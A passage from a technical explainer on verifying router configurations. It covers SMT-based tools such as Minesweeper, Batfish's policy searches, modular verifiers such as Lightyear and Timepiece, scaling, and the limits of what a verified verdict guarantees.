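Most of those simulations would be redundant. R1's configuration treats all lengths from 25 to 32 alike, so simulating one of them is enough. A careful tester could read the route maps, list the cases they distinguish and simulate one announcement for each, but in a real network the cases on different routers combine. A symbolic method does this analysis automatically by reasoning about a variable such as "length" without giving it a value.

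### Solving for a violation

Minesweeper builds the formula

```
F = N and (not P)
```

Minesweeper checks a configuration by building the formula F = N ∧ ¬P. N is true exactly when its variables describe a stable state of the configured network, and P is the property the operator wants. Minesweeper passes F to an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist. A solution to F is a counterexample, a stable state in which P fails. If F has no solution, P holds in every stable state of every environment in the model.

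Beckett and colleagues use variables like these:

| Variable | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| dstIp | The packet's destination address | 0 to 2³² − 1 |
| valid | An announcement is present at this point and covers dstIp | true or false |
| length | The announcement's prefix length | 0 to 32 |
| lp | Its local preference | 0 to 2³² − 1 |
| community | It carries a given tag (one variable for each tag) | true or false |
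| failed(x,y) | The link between x and y is down | 0 or 1 |
| controlfwd(x,y) | Router x chooses y as the next hop | true or false |
| datafwd(x,y) | Router x actually sends the packet to y, given its ACLs | true or false |

The packet variables appear once, while the announcement variables appear at every point where a route may change, such as before and after an import filter.

For the network with the mistake, let *a* be A's announcement, *i* the same route after R1's import rules, *b1* and *b2* the routes that R1 and R2 select, and *o* what R2 announces to B. The variable *tag* is true if a route carries 100:1. Real routes have no field that records where they entered the network, so the formula needs an extra one, here called *fromA*. (Zhang and colleagues call such additions ghost fields.) In slightly simplified form, the main constraints are:

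```
Import at R1:   i.valid  = a.valid
                i.length = a.length
                i.tag    = a.tag or (a.length ≤ 24)
                i.fromA  = true

Choice at R1:   b1 is one of the valid routes at R1
                no valid route at R1 ranks above b1
                (if there are none, b1.valid = false)

Choice at R2:   the same for b2 and the routes at R2

Export to B:    o.valid  = b2.valid and not b2.tag
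                o.fromA  = b2.fromA
```

A similar constraint says that R1 offers *b1* to R2 with its tag intact if it learned the route from outside. Nothing constrains *a* itself, so A may announce anything. The property P says that *o* is never both valid and from A. Its negation is therefore

```
o.valid and o.fromA
```

We can solve this by hand, working backwards. For *o* to be valid, *b2* must carry no tag. For *o* to come from A, *b2* must be the route that R1 passed on, so *i* carries no tag either. The import constraint allows this only if A didn't attach the tag itself and the prefix length is more than 24. One solution has a.valid = true, a.length = 25, a.tag = false and no announcements from anyone else. The solver could also return a /28 or a /32.

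If the operator changes rule 20 to "deny", the import constraint makes *i* valid only for lengths up to 24, and every route with such a length gets the tag. A violation would then need a route that both has the tag and lacks it, so F has no solution. The solver can show this without trying the 33 lengths in turn.

Link failures take little extra writing. The import constraints make a route invalid if it arrives over a failed link, and one more constraint limits the total:

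```
sum of failed(x,y) over all links ≤ 2
```

With 20 links, this line covers all 211 cases.

The constraints for best-route choice must include every route that could compete. In the earlier case of two routers and three outside networks, traffic leaves through N1 when all three networks announce the destination. According to Beckett and colleagues, some earlier tools followed one path at a time and considered only a few routes that might interfere with it. Analyzing N1's route alone gives the correct answer, that traffic leaves through N1. Adding N2's route, which the first router prefers, gives the wrong answer, that it doesn't. Also adding N3's route, which displaces N2's at the second router, restores the correct answer.

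The Minesweeper tutorial, Batfish's *A proactive network analysis and bug-finding tool*, contains a counterexample much like the one above. The user asks whether two border routers of a campus network can always reach a department's subnet. The tool returns a packet to 2.128.0.0 and an announcement of 2.128.0.0/25 from a neighbouring network, which causes one border router to send the campus's own traffic out to the neighbour. With a filter against such announcements, the tool prints "Verified", and it does so again when the user allows any single link to fail.

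On 152 real networks belonging to a large cloud provider, Minesweeper found 120 violations of four properties. In some of them, an outside network could announce the address that engineers use to log in to a router and divert their connections. On artificial data-centre configurations with hundreds of routers, the checks took under five minutes. That speed depended heavily on how Beckett and colleagues wrote the formula. For example, they left the prefix itself out of the variables above, because the destination address and the prefix length already determine it. This omission accounts for most of a 460-fold gain in speed on large networks.

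### When the formula is too hard or incomplete

Even a correct formula can take too long to solve. *Guided Exploration of Control-Plane Routing States* (Schneider, Mégret and Vanbever, 2025) reports a case in which Minesweeper was still running after a day, while the paper's program found every violation in under a second. The program searches through the routes that routers might select. It assigns a route to one router, works out what this implies for the others, and abandons the branch as soon as it finds a contradiction, such as a router ignoring a better route that it must have received. For each stable state that remains, it reports which outside announcements lead there. If the property is that customers' routes take priority over providers', the program can skip every branch in which the customer announces nothing. The tests used artificial configurations, and the program covers only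 part of BGP, so it isn't a like-for-like replacement for Minesweeper.

Other recent verifiers combine simulation with symbolic reasoning. They simulate the exchange of routes, but each router keeps several possible routes, each with a BDD that describes the environments in which the router would select it, so one run covers many environments. Schneider and colleagues point out that such tools can return all the counterexamples, whereas an SMT solver normally returns only one. That one may be an unlikely corner case even if the configuration also has a much more serious fault.

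A symbolic verifier also needs constraints for every protocol feature that a network uses, and experts have so far written these by hand. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026), in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, cite a survey in which operators' most common reason for not using verification was that the tools didn't support their networks' features. They had coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 extend an SMT verifier of about 3,000 lines. The agents added three features, including OSPF areas, which divide a large network into regions.

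The agents used Batfish or emulated routers as a reference. For each test configuration and environment, the reference computed the routes, and two queries checked that the formula allowed this result and no other. Any disagreement went back to the coding agent, while a second agent wrote new tests designed to expose mistakes. Each feature cost between $19 and $42, and each final version agreed with the reference on all its tests, which numbered from 544 to 648. This is good evidence for the tested cases, though it doesn't prove the model is right elsewhere.

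The way an agent writes a formula can also greatly affect how long the verifier takes. Opus and Sonnet wrote formulas for OSPF areas that gave the same verdicts, but on a network of 18 routers, the verifier proved a property in 0.16 seconds with Sonnet's formula and hadn't finished after 20 minutes with Opus's. Opus had included many impossible paths between areas. It found the problem and cut the time to 0.4 seconds after being told only that the formula should scale and being given a measure of the formula's size.

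### Checking a single route map or ACL

Many mistakes involve only one route map or ACL. A complete check is much easier in these cases because it needs neither a simulation of the protocols nor a formula for the whole network. In Batfish, *testRoutePolicies* and *testFilters* show how a route map or ACL treats one route or packet that the user supplies. *searchRoutePolicies* and *searchFilters* look for any route or packet, within limits that the user sets, that is treated in a given way. If the search finds none, no route or packet within those limits is treated that way.

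Batfish's *Analyzing BGP Route Policies* shows the difference between testing and search on two border routers that should reject all private addresses from a customer. Both routers pass a test with 10.0.0.0/24, but a search over all private prefixes finds that the second router accepts 192.168.0.0/32. Its prefix list contains 192.168.0.0/16 without the clause that extends the match to longer prefixes, so the router rejects only the /16 itself.

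The same kind of search finds the planted leak. The following query looks for a route that R1 accepts from A and leaves without the tag:

```
searchRoutePolicies(nodes="R1", policies="FROM-A", action="permit",
    outputConstraints=BgpRouteConstraints(communities="!100:1"))
```

The query would return an announcement with a prefix longer than /24. After the operator fixes rule 20, it returns nothing. A similar query on R2 can confirm that the route map towards B never accepts a route tagged 100:1. These two results don't prove that the network has no leak, because neither query checks that R1 sends its tags to R2. Modular proofs, which combine local checks into a guarantee for the whole network, have to cover such gaps.

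For ACLs, Batfish's *Provably safe ACL and firewall rule changes* recommends three searches. In its example, an engineer wants to allow web traffic from one subnet to the 32 addresses in 18.18.18.0/27. The first search confirms that the old ACL doesn't already permit any of this traffic. The engineer adds the new rules but by mistake types /26, which covers 64 addresses, instead of /27. The second search looks for intended traffic that the new ACL still blocks and finds none. Many engineers would stop there. The third search compares the old and new ACLs on all other traffic and finds a packet to 18.18.18.32 that the old ACL blocked and the new one permits.

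### What a "holds" verdict covers

The methods differ mainly in what they quantify over. Let c be the configuration, H the set of packets in the query and P the property. Batfish's simulation produces one data plane D from c and one environment e₀, while Minesweeper covers a whole set of environments E. When the two tools report that a forwarding property holds, they have established:

```
Batfish:      for every packet p in H,
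                  P is true of p in D(c, e0)

Minesweeper:  for every environment e in E,
              every stable state s of c in e,
              and every packet p in H,
                  P is true of p in s
```

| Check | Routes or packets covered | Environments covered | Part of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| testRoutePolicies, testFilters | The one supplied | None modelled | One route map or ACL |
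| searchRoutePolicies | Every announcement within the stated limits | None modelled | One route map |
| searchFilters | Every packet within the stated limits | None modelled | One ACL |
| Batfish's forwarding analysis | Every packet within the query's limits | The one simulated | All of it |
| Minesweeper | Every packet within the query's limits | All modelled announcements, with up to k link failures | All of it |

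An empty answer from *searchFilters* shows how an ACL treats certain packets, but not whether those packets ever reach the ACL. Minesweeper checks only stable states, so its verdict doesn't cover the moments after a link fails, when routers are still exchanging messages. It also can't produce a counterexample from an environment that has no stable state.

The property P may contain quantifiers of its own. Brown and colleagues note that "Set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" could mean that every host in A reaches every host in B, that every host in A reaches at least one in B, that some host in A reaches all of B, or that some host in A reaches at least one in B. A verifier will correctly check whichever reading the user enters, whether or not it is the one they meant.

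A verifier is sound if its "holds" verdict is always true of its model of the network. *searchRoutePolicies* is not sound for every route map. It handles the common ways of matching and changing routes, but Batfish's *Routing Protocol Sessions and Policies* warns that an unsupported feature can produce an empty answer even when a violation exists. A December 2023 release added support for many more route attributes. The tool logs a warning for each unsupported feature it encounters, so a script that approves changes automatically should check for these warnings as well as an empty answer.

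## How can a proof cover a network of thousands of routers?

Verifiers scale to thousands of routers in two main ways. Modular verifiers split the proof into small checks, each about one router or link, and rely on a theorem that the checks together imply a property of the whole network. Other verifiers analyse the network as a whole but cover fewer environments or spread the work over many servers.

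### Why a single formula stops working

Minesweeper's formula represents every router's selected route as an unknown, and each router's choice depends on its neighbours' choices. If each of 40 routers had two possible routes, there would be 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. A solver can rule out most combinations without trying them, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

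Tang and colleagues tested Minesweeper on artificial networks in which every router exchanges BGP routes with every other router and with one outside neighbour. With 40 routers, Minesweeper had not proved a no-transit policy after two hours. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage*, tested it on parts of Alibaba's wide-area network. Minesweeper took 26 minutes to check which of 20 routers could reach each other, while Batfish took 28 seconds. On a part less than a tenth the size of the whole network, Minesweeper did not finish within 24 hours.

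The difficulty of a proof depends on the question as well as the size of the network, which is why these limits look inconsistent with Minesweeper's earlier results on data centres with hundreds of routers. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues, 2022) compares its own modular verifier with a single Minesweeper-style formula on artificial data centres. The single formula was slightly faster at checking whether every router could reach one fixed destination, but it timed out after two hours with only 80 routers when the destination could be any router at the edge of the data centre.

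### Splitting the proof into local checks

Lightyear, the verifier that Tang and colleagues built, needs more from its user than Minesweeper does. Besides the property, the user supplies an invariant for each router and link, which is a condition that every route there must satisfy. In the three-router network, the property is that R2 never announces A's routes to B, and the invariants could be these:

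| Place | Invariant |
|---|---|
| Links from A, B and the customer into the network | None, because outsiders may announce anything |
| R1, R2, R3 and the links between them | If a route came from A, it carries the tag 100:1 |
| Link from R2 to B | The route did not come from A |
| Links from R1 to A and from R3 to the customer | None |

As in the Minesweeper formula, an extra field called *fromA* records whether a route entered the network from A. R1 sets it to true on routes from A, and R2 and R3 set it to false on routes from their own outside neighbours.

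Lightyear then generates up to three checks for each direction of each link, and an SMT solver decides each one for all possible routes:

```
Import at v:   if r satisfies the invariant of the link u→v,
               and v accepts r and turns it into r',
               then r' satisfies the invariant of v

Export at u:   if r satisfies the invariant of u,
               and u sends r to v as r',
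               then r' satisfies the invariant of the link u→v

Origination:   every route that u creates itself and sends to v
               satisfies the invariant of the link u→v
```

For the three routers, these checks require that R1 tag every route it accepts from A, that no router remove the tag when it sends or receives a route inside the network, and that R2 reject tagged routes when it exports to B. Lightyear also checks that the invariant on the link from R2 to B implies the property, which is trivial here because the two are identical. A mirror-image set of checks on the tag 100:2 shows that R1 never announces B's routes to A.

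Each of the earlier faults makes a particular check fail. If R1 accepts long prefixes without tagging them, its import check for A fails, and the solver returns a route such as a /25. If R1 lacks the line that sends communities to R2, the export check from R1 to R2 fails. If a labelling rule at R2 overwrites the tag on arriving routes, R2's import check fails. A failed check identifies the router and route map at fault, which makes it useful feedback for a language model repairing the configuration. A counterexample from Minesweeper, by contrast, describes a state of the whole network, so an engineer still has to work out which router caused it.

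### Why the local checks are enough

The check at R2 assumes that R1 respects its invariant, and the check at R1 assumes the same of R2. Tang and colleagues show that this reasoning is sound, although it may look circular. Their proof is by induction over the network's history, which they treat as a sequence of events in which routers receive, select and forward routes.

Suppose a route from A does appear somewhere inside the network without its tag, and consider the first event at which this happens.

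- If R2 *received* the untagged route from R1, then R1 had already forwarded it without a tag, so this wasn't the first such event.
- If R2 *selected* it, then R2 had received it with a tag and its import rules removed the tag. The import check rules this out.
- If R1 *forwarded* it, then R1 had selected it with a tag and its export rules removed the tag. The export check rules this out.

R1 can't have selected the route untagged directly from A either, because its import check for A also passed. So there is no first violation, and therefore no violation at all. The same reasoning works for any number of routers between A and B.

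This argument doesn't depend on which links are working or which routes the routers prefer, so its conclusion holds for any external announcements and any combination of failed links and routers. It also holds while routers are still exchanging messages, a period that Minesweeper's verdict doesn't cover.

The number of checks is easy to count for Tang and colleagues' artificial networks. With n routers, there are n(n − 1) internal links, counting each direction separately, and each needs three checks. Each of the n links from outside needs only an import check, and each of the n links to the outside needs an export and an origination check:

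```
3n(n − 1) + n + 2n = 3n²
```

That is 27 checks for 3 routers and 30,000 for 100. The number of checks grows with the square of n only because the number of links does. If each router has a fixed number of links, doubling the routers doubles the checks. Each check concerns one router's rules for one neighbour, so it gets no harder as the network grows. Lightyear verified the no-transit policy on 100 routers in five and a half minutes. The checks can also run in parallel, and after a change to one router, only the checks involving it need to run again.

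### Lightyear in a large cloud network

Tang and colleagues ran Lightyear for six months on the wide-area network of a large cloud provider, where hundreds of routers maintain tens of thousands of BGP sessions. They first checked that the network never accepts 11 kinds of bad routes from its peers, such as routes to addresses that should not appear on the public internet. Each property took at most 15 minutes to verify, even with the checks running one after another.

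Lightyear found 11 real configuration errors this way. None was doing harm at the time, but a failure or a new outside announcement could have triggered them. In one case, a handful of sessions filtered routes differently from hundreds of similar ones, an inconsistency that a reviewer looking at one router's file would have had little reason to notice.

The second use involved private addresses that the provider reuses in dozens of regions. Routes to these addresses must stay within their region and must reach the other wide-area routers there. Lightyear verified both requirements except at one router, which used a community missing from the provider's records. The operators confirmed that this error could have redirected some traffic.

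### Proving that a route arrives

The no-transit rule is a safety property, which states that something bad never happens. Reachability also needs liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens, such as the customer's routes reaching B. For a liveness property, the user gives Lightyear a path, such as customer–R3–R2–B, and describes the good routes at each point on it.

One group of checks verifies that the filters along the path let good routes through. In the three-router network, these checks fail unless R3 strips the tag 100:1 from the customer's announcements. Otherwise the customer could announce a good route with that tag, and R2 would reject it.

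Another group of checks shows that no other route can keep the customer's route from reaching B. For example, A might announce the customer's own prefix, and R1 would tag that announcement and pass it on. If R2 selected it over the customer's route, R2 would have no route for that prefix that it may announce to B. R1 could pass these checks by rejecting the customer's prefixes when they come from A. The resulting guarantee holds for all outside announcements, but only while every link on the chosen path works.

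Lightyear can't prove properties that depend on path length or on the order of preference between routes, such as "R3 uses provider B only when A offers no route". It also checks BGP announcements, not packets, so it would miss an ACL that blocks the customer's traffic.

### Adding time to the invariants

A verifier that covers preferences has to model how a router chooses between routes, and simple local checks on stable states then become unsound. Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues give an example that reduces to three routers, W, V and D. W sends V a genuine route with local preference 100, and V and D exchange routes. The user wrongly states that V and D both hold a different route, with preference 200.

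The check at V passes because D supposedly offers a route that V would prefer to W's, and the check at D passes because V supposedly offers the same route. Each imaginary route justifies the other, so the verifier accepts a false description of the network. Lightyear avoids this error because its invariants must hold for every route a router accepts, including W's, and not just for the best one.

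Timepiece, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues' verifier, solves the problem by attaching a time to each invariant. Let A(v, t) be the set of routes that router v may hold at step t. With init, f and ⊕ as before, the checks are:

```
Start:   init(v) is in A(v, 0)

Step:    if r(u) is in A(u, t) for every neighbour u of v,
         then init(v) ⊕ f(u,v)(r(u)) ⊕ ... is in A(v, t+1)
```

The false claim about V and D now fails at step 0, when neither has a route. If the user changes the claim to "no route, or one with preference 200", it fails at step 1, because V selects W's route. For reachability in the three-router network, the user could state that R3 has a route to the customer from step 1, R1 and R2 have one from step 2, and the providers have one from step 3.

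On a 96-core machine, Timepiece took 2.4 minutes to verify a route-filtering property on a data centre with 2,000 routers. The single formula timed out after two hours with 80 routers. But Timepiece also reached the two-hour limit on one property, with the destination left open, at 1,620 routers. It assumes that all routers exchange messages in lockstep. An extension allows for limited delays, but it can make the invariants more complicated.

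CB-VER, the 2026 verifier by Zhang and colleagues, does not use exact times. For each router, the user describes the routes it might hold at any moment and the routes it should eventually hold. CB-VER then looks for links from a router u to a router v where, once u has settled on a route it should eventually hold and sends it, v must settle too, whatever it held before. If such links connect every router to a starting point, the property holds for any order and delay of messages. Zhang and colleagues proved this in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the links still connect every router after any k of them are removed, the property also holds under k link failures. CB-VER verified four properties on 2,000-router data centres, each within 20 minutes.

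### Scaling without local invariants

Some verifiers scale without needing invariants from the user. *Plankton* (Prabhu, Chou and colleagues, 2019) first groups packets that the network treats alike. It then uses model checking, which explores the states a system can reach one after another, and skips states that cannot affect the answer. *Plankton* reports running up to 10,000 times as fast as earlier tools. *Tiramisu* (2019) instead turns the configurations into layered graphs and runs graph algorithms on them. On university networks, checking each class of traffic took under 3 milliseconds for the simplest policy and about 80 for the hardest. Neither tool covers all possible announcements from outside networks.

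Alibaba's verifier, Hoyan, simulates how routes spread and attaches to each route a small formula that records the link failures under which it would still arrive. Hoyan drops a route as soon as it would need more failures than the user allows. With up to three failures, this left only about 2% of the cases. On the 20-router test, Hoyan then needed 14 seconds, whereas Minesweeper took more than two hours and Batfish and Plankton timed out. Checking all pairs of devices on the full network, which then had hundreds of routers, took about four hours.

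By 2024, Alibaba's network had more than 2,000 routers. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Hoyan that divides the routes among several servers. With ten servers, it simulates the network's routes in 6.6 minutes. A test that added data-centre routers, bringing the total to around 10,000, took 25 minutes. Hoyan starts from the routes that Alibaba's monitoring has recorded, so it doesn't cover route announcements that nobody has made yet.

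According to Yuan and colleagues, misconfiguration now causes 5% of the network's incidents, down from the 56% mentioned earlier. The network changed a lot over those years, so Hoyan may not account for the whole drop, but the drop is still stronger evidence of Hoyan's practical value than any speed test.

*S2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) spreads Batfish's simulation over several servers. Memory is the main obstacle because most prefixes in a data centre reach every switch, so a network of 4,500 switches can hold about 400 million routes. S2 therefore gives each server some of the switches and works through the prefixes in batches, saving each batch to disk. It handled more than 10,000 switches and a billion routes within two hours, while ordinary Batfish ran out of memory above about 2,000 switches.

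The largest networks in these tests came with the narrowest coverage of environments:

| Verifier | Routers | Time | Outside announcements covered | Failures covered in this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 40 | Over 2 hours, unfinished | All | None reported |
| Lightyear | 100, all interconnected | 5.5 minutes | All | Any number |
| Timepiece | 2,000 | 2.4 minutes | All | None |
| Hoyan (2025) | About 10,000 | 25 minutes | Those recorded | None |
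| S2 | Over 10,000 | Under 2 hours | Those supplied | None |

The hardware and the properties differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

### Who supplies the invariants?

Modular verification moves part of the work from the solver to the person who writes the invariants. Timepiece's invariants took only 3 to 21 lines of code per property, and that number didn't grow with the network because routers with the same role share an invariant. But finding the right invariants can take several attempts. Zhang and colleagues needed two or three rounds for three of their seven properties.

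This works best in networks with a regular design. Yuan and colleagues say that Lightyear's approach is hard to apply at Alibaba, partly because it assumes that someone can specify local constraints, which isn't the case there. The network's history may be one reason, since Ye and colleagues describe its configuration as built up through updates by different operators over many years.

A wrong invariant usually wastes time but doesn't lead to a wrong result, because the solver checks every invariant and rejects those that the configuration doesn't maintain. But the solver can't check whether the user chose the right property, defined fields such as *fromA* correctly, or made true assumptions about outsiders. If provider A also had a link to R3 and the user forgot to set *fromA* there, every check could pass while A's routes leaked to B through R3.

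The result of a check can depend on which locations the specification covers. On Internet2, an American research network with over 100,000 lines of configuration, Timepiece verified that internal routes with a certain tag never leave the network. CB-VER checked the same rule and found three violations that Timepiece had missed because its specification excluded some locations. The violations may not be real faults, since the outside networks may never behave as the counterexamples require.

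An unreliable source can safely propose invariants because the solver checks them, provided that someone else sets the property and the assumptions. Tang and colleagues suggest learning invariants from the configurations. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that derives them with a logical solver after the user specifies the order in which the routers should settle. It was up to 27 times faster than solving a single formula, but it solves for all the invariants together and so loses much of the advantage of working locally.

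*Invariant Discovery for Networked Systems* (2026) looks for numerical rules in a network's traffic measurements. A program generates candidate rules from a grammar and tests them against the data. If it fails to rediscover rules that operators already trust, it prompts a language model to widen the grammar. Each resulting rule comes with a tolerance and a record of how often it held. These rules may be useful for monitoring, but a rule that holds 99% of the time can't serve as an invariant in Lightyear's induction, because a single untagged route breaks the proof.

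## What can still go wrong after a configuration has been verified?

A verified configuration can still cause an outage, because the proof applies to a model of the network. Real routers may behave differently from the model, and BGP may settle in a state that the tool did not check. Most models leave out congestion and broken hardware. The checking software can also fail.

### When the model differs from the router

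Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues (2021), in *Metha*, describe a network for which Batfish gave a false "holds" verdict. A backbone connects several zones, and no other zone may reach zone 51, which hosts critical infrastructure at 200.51.0.0/24. Each zone's border router should have an ACL that blocks this traffic, but someone forgot the one in zone 10. The router there does have a line left over from an earlier configuration:

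```
aggregate-address 128.0.0.0 128.0.0.0
```

This line configures the router to announce one route for the upper half of all addresses, and to discard packets in that range if it has no more specific route for them. On a real router, the line takes effect only if BGP has already supplied a more specific route in the range. BGP hasn't done so in this network, so traffic from zone 10 reaches zone 51. Batfish activated the line because of a route that did not come from BGP, and therefore reported that zone 10 discards the traffic and that zone 51 is isolated.

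Metha is a program that searches for errors in verification tools. It generates configurations, runs each one in the tool under test and on virtual routers with Cisco's or Juniper's own software, and compares the resulting routing tables.

The configurations have to be meaningful, or the routers' results wouldn't be worth comparing. Metha builds them from a grammar of the configuration language and adds constraints that a grammar can't express. For example, a route map must exist if another line refers to it, and two BGP neighbours must agree on each other's AS numbers, which identify organisations in BGP. For numerical settings, Metha uses only the minimum, the maximum and one value in between, so an OSPF cost has 3 possible values instead of 65,536.

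There are still far too many combinations, so Metha only makes sure that every *pair* of settings occurs together in some test. With three on/off settings, four tests are enough instead of eight:

```
          a    b    c
Test 1    0    0    0
Test 2    0    1    1
Test 3    1    0    1
Test 4    1    1    0
```

Any two columns contain all four combinations of 0 and 1. For a network of four routers, this method produced 1,794 tests of about two minutes each.

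When the routing tables differ, Metha narrows down the cause by switching statements off. Suppose a test has eight active statements, and statements 2 and 7 together trigger the error. Neither half of the list reproduces it alone, so Metha tries removing a quarter at a time. The error remains without statements 3 and 4, so Metha drops them and continues until only 2 and 7 are left. It then looks for other, independent causes of the same difference. This took 14 extra tests on average.

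Birkner and colleagues found 62 bugs in three tools: 29 in Batfish, 30 in the verifier NV and 3 in the simulator C-BGP. The developers of Batfish and NV confirmed all the bugs in their tools. Ten bugs caused crashes, and the other 52 silently produced wrong routes. In a comparison on Batfish with the same number of tests, the full method exposed 20 bugs, while random configurations that only had to be grammatical exposed 3.

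Every bug involved only one or two statements. This may partly reflect the method, since Metha systematically covers only pairs. Metha compares routing tables, so it would miss an error in how a tool models ACLs. The bugs date from 2020, and the count doesn't measure how often Batfish is wrong about an ordinary network. Brown and colleagues, who develop Batfish, say that users now rarely report modelling errors, and that even a flawed model can reveal serious mistakes.

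According to Brown and colleagues, most such errors come from behaviour that vendors never documented. For example, a BGP neighbour's configuration may refer to a route map that doesn't exist, and vendors' manuals don't specify whether the router should then accept all routes or none. Batfish's developers therefore build small test networks from real router software and compare Batfish with them every day. Implementations can also differ from published standards. When Protogeros and colleagues had coding agents extend a verifier, the agents at first ranked certain routes in the order given in the BGP standard, but the reference implementation used a different order.

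Vendors also implement BGP differently. *Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an incident at ByteDance in which an engineer made a route look longer by adding the company's own AS number to its path. BGP routers normally drop a route whose path contains their own AS number, because this suggests a loop, but some vendors apply the rule only to routes from other organisations. One vendor's router accepted the route and passed it on, and another vendor's routers dropped it. About a third of ByteDance's network incidents over three years came from changes, and 30% of those change-related incidents involved behaviour specific to one vendor.

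### Running the real router software

In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding modelling errors by running the routers' own software instead of a model of the control plane. Their system starts a virtual copy of each router, loads the configurations and waits until the forwarding tables stop changing. It then passes the tables to Batfish's usual packet analysis, which checks all packets. They call this "model-free" verification, although the packet analysis still uses a model of forwarding.

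In an early experiment on three Arista routers in a line, ordinary Batfish reported that the middle router couldn't reach one of its neighbours, although it could with the real software. The configuration gave an interface its address before the line that puts the interface into routing mode, and Batfish ignored the address because it required the opposite order. This false alarm wastes time but is less dangerous than the false verdict about zone 51.

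Features that Batfish doesn't support were a bigger obstacle. Krentsel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tried Batfish on 1,500 configurations from production routers, and it failed to parse any of them. They also ran the survey mentioned earlier, in which missing features were the most common barrier to verification, named by 74% of the respondents who knew verification tools. The survey had only 30 respondents in all, recruited partly through online forums.

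Each virtual Arista router needs half a processor core and a gigabyte of memory. A cluster of 17 machines ran 1,000 of them. In a copy of 30 production routers from several vendors, the software took 12 to 17 minutes to start, and the routes settled about 3 minutes after the routers received their configurations and millions of recorded announcements.

Coverage is the larger problem, because each run produces the data plane for only one environment. The earlier network, with 20 links of which at most two fail, has 211 cases. At 3 minutes each, running them one after another would take ten and a half hours. Including every combination of prefix lengths from the two providers raises the total to 243,916 cases, which would take about 17 months. A running emulation may settle faster after a small change. ByteDance's settled within ten seconds when engineers took a device out of service, but even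 at that speed the full set would take four weeks. Using more machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work.

Protogeros and colleagues respond that verifiers should keep the model and let agents correct it, as in their experiment described earlier. In most runs, however, a model that had passed all previous tests failed new ones. The researchers have no measure of how many errors remain when the test-writing agent has no more tests to propose. They also used Batfish as the reference for two of the three features, so any error in how Batfish handles those features could carry over to the new model. They concede that for a small set of environments, such as all single-link failures, running each case may be faster than solving a formula.

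### Several stable states, or none

Even a perfect model may not predict a single stable state for the network. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, model how BGP routers choose paths to one destination. Each router ranks the paths it is willing to use. A path is available to a router if it goes directly to the destination or extends the path that a neighbour currently uses. A solution, which is a stable state of the network, gives every router the highest-ranked path available to it.

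In their example DISAGREE, routers 1 and 2 each have a direct link to the destination and a link to each other. Each prefers to go through the other:

```
Router 1:   1→2→0,   otherwise 1→0
Router 2:   2→1→0,   otherwise 2→0
```

If both routers have a path, there are four possibilities:

| Router 1 | Router 2 | Stable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→0 | 2→0 | No | Each can switch to the path it prefers |
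| 1→2→0 | 2→1→0 | No | Each relies on a direct path that the other isn't using |
| 1→2→0 | 2→0 | Yes | Router 1 has its favourite, and router 2 can't go through router 1 without a loop |
| 1→0 | 2→1→0 | Yes | The same, with the routers' roles swapped |

This pattern caused the two border routers in the earlier simulation to keep switching at the same time. Brown and colleagues describe it as a common design.

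Suppose router 2's direct link has a firewall that the operator requires all traffic to pass through. This property holds in only one of the two stable states, the one where router 2 uses that link. Batfish computes only one of the states, so its result depends on the order in which it processes the routers. An emulation also ends in one state per run, though repeated runs may reach both. Minesweeper's formula allows every stable state, so its solver should find the one that violates the property.

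A brief fault can move the network from the good state to the bad one. If router 2's direct link fails, router 1 falls back on its own link and router 2 goes through router 1. When the link comes back, router 2 keeps going through router 1 because it prefers that path. The configuration and the environment are the same as before the fault, but traffic now bypasses the firewall.

Three routers in a ring can be configured so that they have no stable state. Suppose router 1 prefers to reach a destination through router 2, router 2 through 3, and router 3 through 1, but only when that neighbour uses its own direct link to the destination. Each router then uses its direct link exactly when the next one doesn't. In a stable state, direct and indirect paths would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three routers, so they keep changing their choices. Batfish detects this and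 reports that routing doesn't converge.

Minesweeper can't produce a counterexample from an environment where the network has no stable state, so every property technically holds there, even two that contradict each other. A user can guard against this by asking the solver whether the network has any stable state in that environment. Griffin and colleagues prove that this question is NP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly in every case. They also give an example network that has exactly one stable state, but none after a single link fails.

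A network that has a stable state may not reach it. Another example from Griffin and colleagues has exactly one stable state, but BGP can cycle for an arbitrarily long time before settling there. They also show that if the routers' preferences contain no circular conflict of a kind they call a dispute wheel, the network has exactly one stable state and always reaches it. Their model leaves out BGP between routers of the same organisation, so the result doesn't cover every design.

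### What the verdict leaves out

Most verifiers check the network after its routes have settled, but packets can be misrouted before then. In the earlier OSPF example, R1 reaches R3 through R2 at a total cost of 4, and the direct link from R1 to R3 costs 10. If the link between R2 and R3 fails, R2 detects the failure first and starts sending packets for R3 through R1, which still sends them back to R2. The packets loop between the two routers until R1 learns of the failure and switches to its direct link. Checking only the settled routes before and after the failure would not reveal this loop.

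The period before routes settle is usually short, but not always. Krentsel and colleagues report a case in which two vendors' timers interacted badly after a major link was cut. The network took so long to settle that it suffered tens of minutes of severe congestion. Lightyear's proofs cover this period, but only for properties of route announcements.

Congestion can also occur when every packet has a valid path. In a second incident at ByteDance, an engineer took traffic off a router by disabling a group of its BGP neighbours, then later re-enabled the group. On that vendor's equipment, disabling a group also deletes the lines that assign neighbours to it, and re-enabling it doesn't restore them. One neighbour's route lost a policy that had made its path longer, so it became the shortest route and all the traffic moved onto one link. A reachability check would have passed. Comparing the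 intended configurations before and after the maintenance would have shown no difference, because the engineer meant them to be identical.

Gao and colleagues also mention incidents caused by how routers split traffic across links. A router typically computes a number from each packet's header and uses it to pick a link. If the next router uses the same calculation, it may get the same result for every packet it receives, so it sends them all over one link and leaves the other idle. Predicting this requires information about the traffic as well as the routes. Some verifiers can check such performance questions, but Protogeros and colleagues note that the general ones scale poorly.

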